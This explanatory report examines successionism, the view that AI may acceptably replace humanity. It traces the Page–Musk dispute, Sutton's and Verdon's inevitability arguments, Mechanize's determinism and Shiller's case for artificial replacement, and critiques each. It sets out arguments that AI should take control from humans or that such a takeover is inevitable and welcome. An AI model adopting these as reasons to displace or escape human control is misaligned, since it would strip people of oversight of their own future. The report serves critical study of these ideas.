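# Successionism: the view that AI may acceptably replace humanity, and its effect on the race to build AI

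## What successionism claims and where it came from

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to take humanity's place. Some successionists mean only that machines should eventually make the decisions that shape the future. Others would accept human extinction, as long as the machines survived. AI researchers, technologists and a few philosophers have defended versions of the view. The best-known exchange about it was a private one between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

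### The dispute between Larry Page and Elon Musk

The outline is much the same in every account. Musk worried that machines smarter than people might destroy humanity. Page looked forward to such machines, thought Musk's worry misplaced, and called him a "speciesist". Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 to condemn experiments on animals, and Page applied it to Musk for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

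Accounts of the argument agree in outline but differ on details that bear on what Page believes. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue, published the earliest account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He wrote that Page made a "passionate" case that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win. Tegmark also wrote that Page expected things to turn out well if people left digital minds free, which is quite different from being content to see humanity die. Tegmark was not neutral, since Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but he published his account nine years before anyone argued about the episode in court.

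Accounts of the quarrel give different dates. The New York Times placed it at Musk's three-day 44th birthday party at a Napa Valley resort in 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*. In that account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put a birthday-party quarrel in 2013, according to Xataka On's *Larry Page Once Considered Giving Elon Musk His Fortune to Colonize Mars*. The Journal essay gives 2017 as the date of a conversation, which is probably a mistake for the year of Tegmark's book. The two men may well have had the argument more than once.

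Musk's own version has hardened over time. In an April 2023 interview with the television host Tucker Carlson, quoted in Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*, he said that Page wanted "a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", and had called him a speciesist when he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right. Three years later, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

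That sentence is the strongest evidence that Page accepts human extinction, and Musk is its only source. He gave this account more than a decade after the event, in a lawsuit where it helped him by explaining why he had wanted OpenAI to be a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes" and pointed out that Musk now runs a competing for-profit laboratory (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was judging OpenAI's conduct, not Page's opinions.

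Page does not seem to have given his side in public. CNN asked Google for comment for *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) but printed none. Page has spoken publicly of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) as a goal for Google, but many people want that without wanting to be replaced by it. It is fairly safe to say that Page defended the rise of digital minds as a good thing and used the word "speciesist", but it is much less certain that he would not mind human extinction.

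### Who steers, and who is left

Both men were thinking of superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at practically every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion. People who worry about such a system usually worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to correct it. They fear a takeover, in which AI systems permanently displace humans from control, whether or not any humans survive. Humanists, meaning here people who believe humans should go on living and steering their own future, consider a takeover a catastrophe. A successionist may consider the same event good, or at least tolerable.

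Solving alignment would not settle the disagreement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this point in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), arguing that a perfectly obedient AI may still serve people who do not much care whether humanity survives. Some of the people whose goals an aligned AI pursues may be successionists.

Successionists may accept either of two degrees of succession. In **control succession**, AI systems make the decisions that shape the future, and humans may live on. Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels are the usual example of how this might go well. In them, vast machine intelligences called Minds run a civilisation where people live long, free and pleasant lives, but human choices no longer determine its direction. Giving a machine a particular job, such as allocating hospital beds, falls well short of control succession as long as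 people can take the job back.

In **experiential succession**, AI systems are the only minds left, so whatever is good or bad in the universe happens to them. This could come about peacefully if people gradually stopped having children, the last human died of old age, and machines went on to settle other stars. There might still be a great deal of thought and even happiness, but all of it would be the machines'. The definition would also apply if humans were killed, because it depends only on which minds remain.

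A person can welcome the Culture and reject the empty Earth. The reverse is much harder to hold, because once there are no humans, machines are in control by default, unless they follow dead people's instructions forever. The two accounts of Page differ over which kinds of succession he accepts. "Let the best minds win", as the Journal essay retells Tegmark, commits Page to letting machines take control if they turn out to be better at it. The reply that Musk swore to also commits Page to experiential succession.

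### With conditions or without

Successionists also disagree about which machines may replace humanity. Conditional successionists accept only AI with certain qualities, most commonly consciousness. If only machines survive and they feel nothing, nothing good or bad will happen to anyone again. Someone who hoped for a universe of richer minds would have to call that a disaster, about as complete as the one humanists fear. Other possible requirements are kindness, curiosity and the capacity to keep developing. The writer and entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humanity should want it to inherit the future.

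An unconditional successionist accepts whatever AI proves most capable as humanity's successor, whether or not it has an inner life. Page's slogan could express this view or a conditional one, depending on whether "best" means strongest or most valuable.

The distinction matters because a conditional successionist who learns that the next system probably has no feelings loses the reason for standing aside, which an unconditional one would still have. Conditions are also hard to check. Nina Panickssery, who rejects successionism, observed in *Why I am not a successionist* that its sensible defenders add caveats about how difficult it will be to define value correctly or to tell whether an AI is really pursuing it. Someone can therefore be a successionist in principle and still object to every AI that anyone is likely to build soon.

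### Views that are easy to mistake for it

People can forecast that AI will replace humanity without finding that acceptable. Critch gave humanity about an 85% chance of not surviving the development of AI, and he wrote the essay to help lower that number. His estimate combined a 35% chance of extinction after losing control of an early system with a further 50% chance that people gradually cede the economy to machines until it no longer supports human life. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) later catalogued ways AI might kill everyone and presented them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Taking extinction seriously does not make either work successionist.

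Resignation is closer to successionism and easier to confuse with it, because a resigned person may also stop resisting. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* interprets a 2025 post by Musk as a sign that he had given up after more than a decade of trying to reconcile a human future with superintelligence. If that interpretation is right, Musk has not come to agree with Page. One way to tell the two attitudes apart is to imagine a safe and reliable method of keeping humans in charge. A resigned person would gladly use it, while a successionist would question why anyone should.

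In practice, people often combine the belief that AI will inevitably replace humanity with the belief that this would be good. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes successionist ideologies as including those that frame the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable, in any combination. Somebody who says "it is coming anyway, so we may as well welcome it" holds both beliefs. But an inevitable event is not necessarily good, and somebody who believes only that replacement is inevitable is not a successionist.

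Transhumanism is the project of changing humans, by drugs, genes, implants or eventually by copying minds into computers. Most transhumanists want to be around to enjoy the result. Musk described the aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as "AI-human symbiosis", and he presented it to the court as a safety measure for humans. But if someone copies her mind into a machine and edits the copy for a thousand years, it is not obvious whether humanity has changed or been replaced. Page, who according to the Times account expected people to merge with machines, may have seen little difference. A clear case of accepting replacement is what Critch calls "sacrificial transhumanism", the belief that humanity is worth giving up to reach a transhuman future.

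The last of these related views is the wish for humanity to end without a successor. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for the sake of other living things, and does not seek to put machines in their place. If an asteroid sterilised the Earth tomorrow, a pure misanthrope might count humanity's disappearance as a gain, while a successionist would mourn because no AI could then succeed humanity. Misanthropy can still lead someone to successionism, and Critch lists it among the routes.

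Some of his other routes to successionism make the term too broad. He includes egoists who pursue their own goals at humanity's expense, and people so focused on the short term that they ignore what follows, and he compares them to tobacco and oil executives. Such people may help cause a takeover, but they don't necessarily think it would be acceptable. The term is worth reserving for people who approve of a takeover, because carelessness about one calls for different remedies.

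### From Butler to Critch

The idea that machines might succeed humanity predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and that people were creating their own successors, who would one day treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs. Butler was at least partly joking, and he was not a successionist, since he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

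In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw and welcomed a "postbiological" world in which machines surpass and displace humanity. He asked readers to think of these machines as humanity's children, who carry on what their parents value, and writers on the subject have used the family metaphor ever since. Moravec also described how a human mind might be moved into a machine, which would let transformed people live in that world, so transhumanists claim him too.

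In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on building artificial brains, predicted that a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", would kill billions of people. His "Cosmists" want to build artilects and accept the risk that the machines will destroy humanity, while his "Terrans" would fight to forbid them. The Cosmists accept a risk of extinction for the sake of what they might create. This is a weaker position than being content with extinction if it comes, and a fair number of people in AI might share it.

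Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Based Beff Jezos. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that he has described e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has said the movement has no particular allegiance to biology as the medium of intelligence, which puts it near the unconditional end of the range. Many people who adopted the label didn't go that far and used it mainly to oppose regulation.

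The word "successionism" came last, and writers on the subject usually credit it to Critch. He introduced it "for lack of a better" term in an essay published on 12 October 2024, which also circulates as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He evidently knew of no existing name, which supports the credit but doesn't prove that nobody had used the word before him. The AI researcher Richard Sutton had already used the root in a talk called "AI Succession" the year before. Critch applied the word only to people who foresee that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept that. Later writers have widened it to include people who would hand over control to AI but keep humans alive, and this report uses the wider sense.

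## The argument that AI succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Richard Sutton, who gave the "AI Succession" talk in 2023, predicts that AI will succeed humanity whether or not people want it to, and he thinks they should be glad. He helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, makes much the same forecast and value judgement but bases them on thermodynamics.

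### Sutton's four premises

Sutton set out his forecast for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, as an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organisation can speak for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
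4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. He gave the same four premises in a keynote in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). None of the premises includes a date. In a lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had earlier put the odds of something like artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

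Sutton's conclusion is much weaker than it sounds because it covers augmented humans as well as AI. If people with brain implants ran the world in 2200, his forecast would be correct, and many humanists would not object. To show that AI will replace humanity, he would also have to show that machines will outcompete augmented people. That is plausible, since the skull limits the size of a brain and data centres have no such limit, but he did not argue for it in the interview.

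The first premise is meant to show that nobody can prevent succession, because nobody is in charge. But people can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, though those states agree on very little else. AI would be harder to forbid, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals and much less money was at stake. These differences show only that succession would be hard to prevent, not that it is certain.

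The lack of a world government makes succession inevitable only if the yearly risk of somebody building a superintelligence never dwindles towards zero, and Sutton gives no argument that it won't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 2% a year despite all efforts at prevention. If it stays at 2%, the chance that nobody has built one after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 36% after fifty years, 13% after a hundred and less than 2% after two hundred, so Sutton would be right eventually. But if people get better at prevention and the risk falls steadily, halving every twenty years, the chance that nobody *ever* builds one levels off at about 55%.

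Sutton's argument doesn't really need the second premise, because engineers already build systems they understand poorly. He complained to Patel that nobody really knows what information large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have absorbed. Few AI researchers would dispute the third premise, at least for particular skills. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at Go without studying any human games.

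The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a broader objection to the word "superhuman". In her essay "The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think" (2024), she argues that developers can claim to be close to superhuman AI only because they have narrowed the meaning of human intelligence to performing economically valuable tasks. A machine could beat everyone at those tasks and still lack much of what people value in one another. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares today's systems to mirrors because engineers train them on records of what people have already said and done.

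Sutton has a good answer to the comparison with mirrors. He agrees that systems trained on human data are limited, and he expects their successors to learn from their own experience instead. His answer on "superhuman" is weaker. He told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition supports his fourth premise, because an agent better at achieving goals will usually be better at getting money and influence. But it also means the most intelligent agent may have goals that nobody else would want it to achieve.

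The fourth premise is doubtful within a single species, because the cleverest people in a country rarely govern it. It is much more plausible when the gap in intelligence is wide, as between humans and gorillas, whose survival depends on what humans decide. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who debated Sutton in 2023, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have wiped out many species, from the moa to the great auk, mostly by hunting them or taking over their habitats. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. If such approaches can work, a very intelligent agent need not end up in control.

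An AI far more intelligent than humans would not necessarily hold power over them. A superintelligence that reliably pursued its owners' goals might gain enormous resources on their behalf, much as a good fund manager does, but the owners would still be in charge. The fourth premise leads to control succession only if alignment fails or people choose to give up control.

### Is the future already written?

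Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, have a more general reason for thinking that nobody can hold AI back. Their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written" argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They consider the choice between AI tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a false one, because agents would be so much more useful that somebody is bound to build them. They say the only real decision is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to do it. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the essay at length to rebut it.

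Much of their evidence is that separate societies arrived at the same inventions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Inventions also tend to follow quickly once what they depend on exists. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

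Drago answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never built a cart. Some historians say this was because they had no animals to pull one, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also gives examples of governments and companies changing the order in which technologies arrive. The Apollo programme reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip, and decades of subsidy made renewable energy competitive with coal. Google helped AI arrive sooner by publishing the design behind modern language models, a decision he says did not maximise its profits.

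These examples are good evidence against "the same order" but much weaker evidence against "eventually", because most of them show people speeding something up. Anyone who hopes to stop succession needs examples of people holding back.

Barnett and his co-founders concede that governments have restrained nuclear power, but they point out that coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They argue that the fair test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. That record is more mixed than they suggest. Eight decades after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

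Limiting how many countries have a weapon is different from preventing anyone from building the first one, though, and a single uncontrollable superintelligence might be enough for a takeover. Human cloning is a closer parallel in that respect, because there is still no credible report of a cloned person, even though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But cloning people wouldn't win a war or make a country rich, so the three founders could fairly say that it never tested their claim.

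Countries wanted nuclear weapons because the weapons would serve whoever owned them. Economic and military competition gives people a similar reason to build AI that serves them, but not AI that will displace them, unless they misjudge the danger or don't mind. There is no clear historical test of whether people would resist a technology that could give them an overwhelming advantage but could also end their control for good.

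Drago complains that the founders' position is unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair, but his own case has a similar weakness, because he can always say that a society that adopted a technology might have chosen differently. Both sides also have an interest in persuading people, because they are recruiting. Mechanize wants people to work on automating jobs, and Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, wants talented people to build AI that keeps workers employed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements over how technology changes, not disputes about material facts. That seems right here, because determinists and sceptics will draw different conclusions from the same history of wheels and reactors.

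The Mechanize essay is about jobs and does not call for machines to replace humanity, but full automation could be a step towards control succession. *Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to the three founders by a fellow technological determinist, who worries about AI because of that determinism. Governments that no longer depended on their citizens' labour would have little need to treat them well, so citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

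### The age of design

Sutton hardly uses the four premises when he argues that succession should be welcomed. He asked Patel to set aside the human view and take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, the universe has four great stages. It began with dust, which formed stars. Stars made planets, and life arose on at least one of them. Living things are now producing the fourth stage, in which intelligent beings are designed.

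Sutton cares most about the change from life to design. Plants, animals and people are all replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child without being able to design one. If people understood intelligence well enough to design it, they could change it in new ways and at new speeds, and the designed minds could design others. According to BetaKit's report on his 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, he said that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create machines that will themselves design things. He also thinks that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

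The order of the stages is no evidence that they are getting better. Most cosmologists expect a later stage in which the stars have burned out and almost nothing happens, and coming last does not make that stage better than ours. The universe also has no point of view. When the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase, he meant that one person's good matters no more than another's. If Sutton used it in that sense, he would have to count the interests of the eight billion people whom AI might displace.

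The successors people get may also differ from the ones Sutton celebrates. He admires designed minds because their makers would understand them, but his forecast would still come true if a company built a superintelligence by trial and error and nobody understood it. By his own account, such understanding is the main thing that separates design from replication.

Sutton also argues that humanity's record is bad enough that he is open to change, and he regards it as a kind of entitlement to insist that the future must always suit humans because they were here first. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian who was sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what was coming before supporting it. He made a similar point about kinship, noting that Nazis were human but nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them. Humanity's poor record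 is therefore a reason to want something better, but Sutton still has to show that AI would be better.

He is inconsistent about how good the outcome would be. Truthdig's "Team Human vs. Team Posthuman" quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession. In Singapore he called the likely result of AI development an "unalloyed good". But right after giving Patel the four premises, he conceded that the outcome could be good, less good or bad. That concession is much easier to defend than his slogans, and it makes his position more conditional than they suggest.

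Later in the same interview he added that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. A change is voluntary only if people can turn it down, and he says that humanity as a whole cannot.

### What thermodynamics can and cannot show

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, tries to ground the argument in physics. He argues that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and disperse it as heat. Living things do this well and reproduce, making more things that do it. Intelligence does it better because it can find energy that was previously out of reach. He counts firms and markets as a larger kind of intelligence, and thinks machine minds could carry the process to other stars. He concludes that e/acc should follow "the will of the universe" and speed up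 the process.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, whose theory of "dissipative adaptation" deals with systems that an outside source keeps feeding with energy. He built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings, which is roughly the heat it gives off divided by the temperature. After a billiards shot, friction brings the balls to rest and slightly warms the cloth. In principle the cloth could return the heat and send every ball back to its starting place, but ΔS is so large that nobody will ever see this happen.

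England used this to compare two states in which a system might end up. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, which closely examines his work and e/acc's interpretation of it, finds no mistake in the derivation but explains that the result depends on four factors. A system is more likely to reach a state if the state is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system can more easily change back from it, if reaching it dissipates more energy on average, and if every route to it dissipates a similar amount. Verdon relies on the third factor, but the others can cancel it out, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a living planet.

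Mercury, for example, has no life, but it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth, because although it is smaller, it is much nearer the Sun. Life also does little to increase the amount of energy that Earth disperses. Sunlight that falls on a forest ends up as heat, as it would on bare rock, although the comparison isn't exact because plants alter how much light the ground reflects. England's result shows how driven matter can become organised, but nobody can use it to predict that life will appear in a given place, let alone intelligence or AI.

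The theory also applies only to systems with an outside source of energy. Earth has the Sun, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has no such source, so the theory cannot be used to show what the universe "wants". And if dispersing energy were the goal, civilisation would be a poor way to pursue it. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars put together, and throwing matter into a large one creates far more entropy than any living thing could make from the same matter.

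Verdon's own wording avoids this result, but only by switching terms partway through. He begins by saying that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into *entropy*, and ends by praising civilisations that turn it into *utility*, meaning something useful or good for somebody. He gives no equation that derives the second claim from the first. He presents the text as quickly written notes and speaks of having "faith" in the process, so it may be fairer to read the physics as inspiration than as proof.

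Another part of his case does not depend on the physics. He argues that societies are too complicated for anyone to control from the top, so they do better when many people can try different things. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. This has some force as an argument against heavy-handed regulation. But fitness in Fisher's sense only means leaving more descendants, and bacteria are very fit by that measure. A free contest between minds would favour the ones that spread, which may not be the ones worth having.

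### From "is" to "ought"

In the summary of his UCLA talk on 10 February 2026, *The future of AI*, Sutton says that people can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" they should embrace it with courage and pride. David Hume criticised this kind of reasoning in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality kept moving from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Sutton's conclusion follows only if the next step is always good, and nature's record does not support that. For most of history, natural causes killed a large share of children before they grew up, and people were right to prevent those deaths.

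If succession were truly certain, trying to prevent it forever would be a waste of effort, and nobody has a duty to attempt the impossible. Giving up might also be a relief, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats this as part of the belief's appeal. But inevitability gives nobody a reason to want succession, just as the certainty that patients will eventually die gives doctors no reason to hasten their deaths.

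Trying to hasten succession makes sense only if people can change its date and an earlier date is better. Barnett and his co-founders prefer an earlier date because they think full automation is desirable. That value judgement, not determinism, supports their decision to build. If people can bring the date forward, they can presumably also delay it. Drago goes further and says that anyone who truly thought a cause inevitable would see no need to work for it. This goes too far, since a believer may see the work as part of how the inevitable comes about, but the believer still has to explain why it should come sooner.

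Vallor objects to letting any forecast replace a choice. In *The AI Mirror* she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no ready-made nature and must keep deciding what to become. If she is right, people who treat the future of AI as settled have made a choice while denying that they had one. A determinist can reply that she has shown only that people make choices, not that their choices will change the outcome. That reply is fair about the distant future but much weaker about the next few decades, when people can still affect which systems companies build and how well anyone understands them beforehand.

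Sutton's best defence is that he is giving advice about attitudes, not deriving values from cosmology. He thinks fear leads people to demand central control of AI or of one another, which breeds conflict and stifles the cooperation that good things come from. If succession is coming regardless, meeting it calmly might make a good outcome more likely. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the causal claim that caution will do more harm than good, and the inevitability of succession would not support that claim.

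BetaKit reports that Sutton's examples of central control include letters calling for a pause, limits on computing power and attempts to align AI with people's goals. But he admits that succession could turn out well or badly, so someone who accepted all four of his premises might still support all of these measures to help it turn out well.

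## The argument that AI minds could matter more than ours

Sutton never shows that AI successors would be better than people. Some philosophers and futurists have tried to, and their argument does not depend on succession being inevitable. It goes roughly like this:

1. What matters morally is how well lives go for the beings who live them. Their species does not matter in itself.
2. Artificial minds could have much better lives than humans have, or there could be many more of them.
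3. Humans and artificial minds cannot both have the future, because they would compete for the same resources.
4. If two populations cannot both have the future, the one with the better lives should get it.

Successionists conclude that humans should give way. They usually defend the first premise by accusing their opponents of speciesism, but many humanists could accept that premise. If a machine really felt agony, the fact that it was made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering. The later premises are much more doubtful.

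### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the fullest philosophical version of this argument. Shiller argues that people may one day be able to design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. He concludes that, in that case, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

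He assumes two things. The first is that engineers will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He admits that consciousness is probably the most controversial part of this assumption and he cannot properly defend it in the paper. The second is that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution favoured survival over wellbeing, so people grow frail, want things they cannot have and are often cruel to one another.

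The ethical part of the argument starts from what philosophers call the nonidentity problem. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for our distant descendants. But energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, a different policy would have produced a different set of people. Those living in the ruined climate would not exist without the policy that ruined it, and if their lives were still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. Anyone who still thinks the policy wrong must believe that we have reason to care how well off future generations are, whoever they turn out to be.

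Shiller turns that belief into two principles. His Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. His Future Beneficence Principle requires us to improve their wellbeing greatly where we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if this changes who they will be. He thinks it is hard to accept the first principle and reject the second. Someone who declines to help a stranger can say that the stranger is no worse off than before, but people whose existence depends on our choice have no earlier condition to compare with. We can only choose between a future with more wellbeing and one with less. He adds that most large policies probably do some harm in the far future, so a rule that counted only harms might forbid even policies that do good on the whole.

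The philosopher Julian Savulescu had argued that parents who can choose among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to limit this principle to biological children.

He asks less of people now alive than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but he does not claim that anyone has a strict duty to take part. He also allows that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to have biological children anyway.

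He also answers several objections. One is that people could improve themselves instead. He replies that human bodies are hard to repair and would still need a lot of food and land. Another is that hardship gives life depth. He says designers could give artificial creatures exactly as much hardship as is good for them, whereas it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans already had the right amount. A third is that variety is valuable. He answers that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

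A short reply, Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), objects that people have always improved their lives by becoming more artificial, for instance by inventing writing. This is a good reason not to draw a sharp line between the natural and the artificial, but it has little bearing on Shiller's conclusion, because his proposal, unlike writing, would eventually leave no humans.

### How much room do humans need?

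Allowing for token human communities is a bigger concession than Shiller seems to think. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If artificial minds can live in space, as many successionists expect, ten billion humans could keep the whole planet and still count as a token community, because their successors would have nearly all the energy in the solar system.

The third premise therefore holds only if artificial minds have to live on Earth, or if every resource must be put to its best use. A strict maximiser would accept the second condition, since even a billionth of the Sun's output might support an enormous number of artificial minds. But few people think a family should leave its home because happier tenants could move in.

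### Are people replaceable?

The fourth premise treats lives as interchangeable. The philosopher Tom Regan criticised utilitarianism for this, comparing it to valuing what is in a cup but not the cup itself. If people are only containers for wellbeing, nothing is lost when one person is replaced by another with the same amount of it. Yet a doctor who killed a moderately happy patient so that a happier person could be born would have done something terrible, even if total happiness went up.

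Shiller avoids this case because nobody in his scenario dies early, but it is less clear that his principle rules it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 digital lives. If getting them required killing all eight billion people alive today, there would be about one death for every 10^48 lives, which is clearly a "comparatively low cost." To rule this out, Shiller needs something besides the Future Beneficence Principle, such as a right not to be killed. But if people have rights that no amount of future happiness can outweigh, they are not mere containers.

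The peaceful version is harder to fault. Jan Narveson, another philosopher, held that we have a moral reason to make people happy but no moral reason to create happy people. In his view, a gentle decline in births wrongs nobody, because a child who is never conceived can't be wronged. But the same is true of an artificial mind that is never built. Narveson would therefore permit the extinction Shiller defends but deny that there was any reason to bring it about. Shiller can answer that Narveson's view also makes it hard to explain why we shouldn't ruin the climate for people who would not otherwise exist. This is a real problem for the view, and philosophers have not found a generally accepted way to avoid it.

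Another possibility is that valuable things deserve some protection once they exist, even from slightly better replacements. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism about value. Rudolf Laine, who co-founded Workshop Labs with Drago, illustrates a related worry with a forest. A visitor loves its greenness, smells and birdsong, and somebody offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that provide more of each. Refusing seems reasonable, even if the visitor cannot say exactly what would be lost.

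A plastic forest is too easy to reject, though. Suppose the new forest were alive, with trees as tall as redwoods, far more species and no mosquitoes. Many people would happily let it replace a run-down plantation, so their attachment to what exists is not absolute, but they would probably object if it replaced every forest on Earth. They would also judge it by standards they had learnt from existing forests, and nobody can be sure of having such standards for minds very unlike our own.

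Creating new minds doesn't require getting rid of old ones. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making artificial beings could give our lives more meaning. One of his reasons is that they could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that go on after we die. People could create them for this reason and still have children.

### Faggella's worthy successor

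Shiller wants successors who live well, while Daniel Faggella cares more about what they could become. The notes to Faggella's interview *Joscha Bach* describe his "worthy successor" series as an exploration of posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He thinks such an intelligence must both be conscious and be able to keep opening up new powers and new forms of value, a capacity he calls autopoiesis.

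Faggella uses "potentia", a term from the philosopher Spinoza, for all the powers by which living things persist and act, including shells, eyesight, language and science. Life has been adding to these powers for billions of years, and he sees no reason why that should stop with us. He compares humans to sea snails, which have no idea what music or mathematics is. If snails had been able to keep the world as it suited them, neither would exist. He thinks people who want humans to remain in charge forever are making the same mistake, and mocks their hopes as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

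The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a more careful version of this thought in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. Just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, there may be things humans could never understand. Perhaps future minds will have some property that we lack and cannot imagine, which he calls Z, and perhaps Z will raise their moral standing above ours by giving them a new kind of importance, not just more intelligence.

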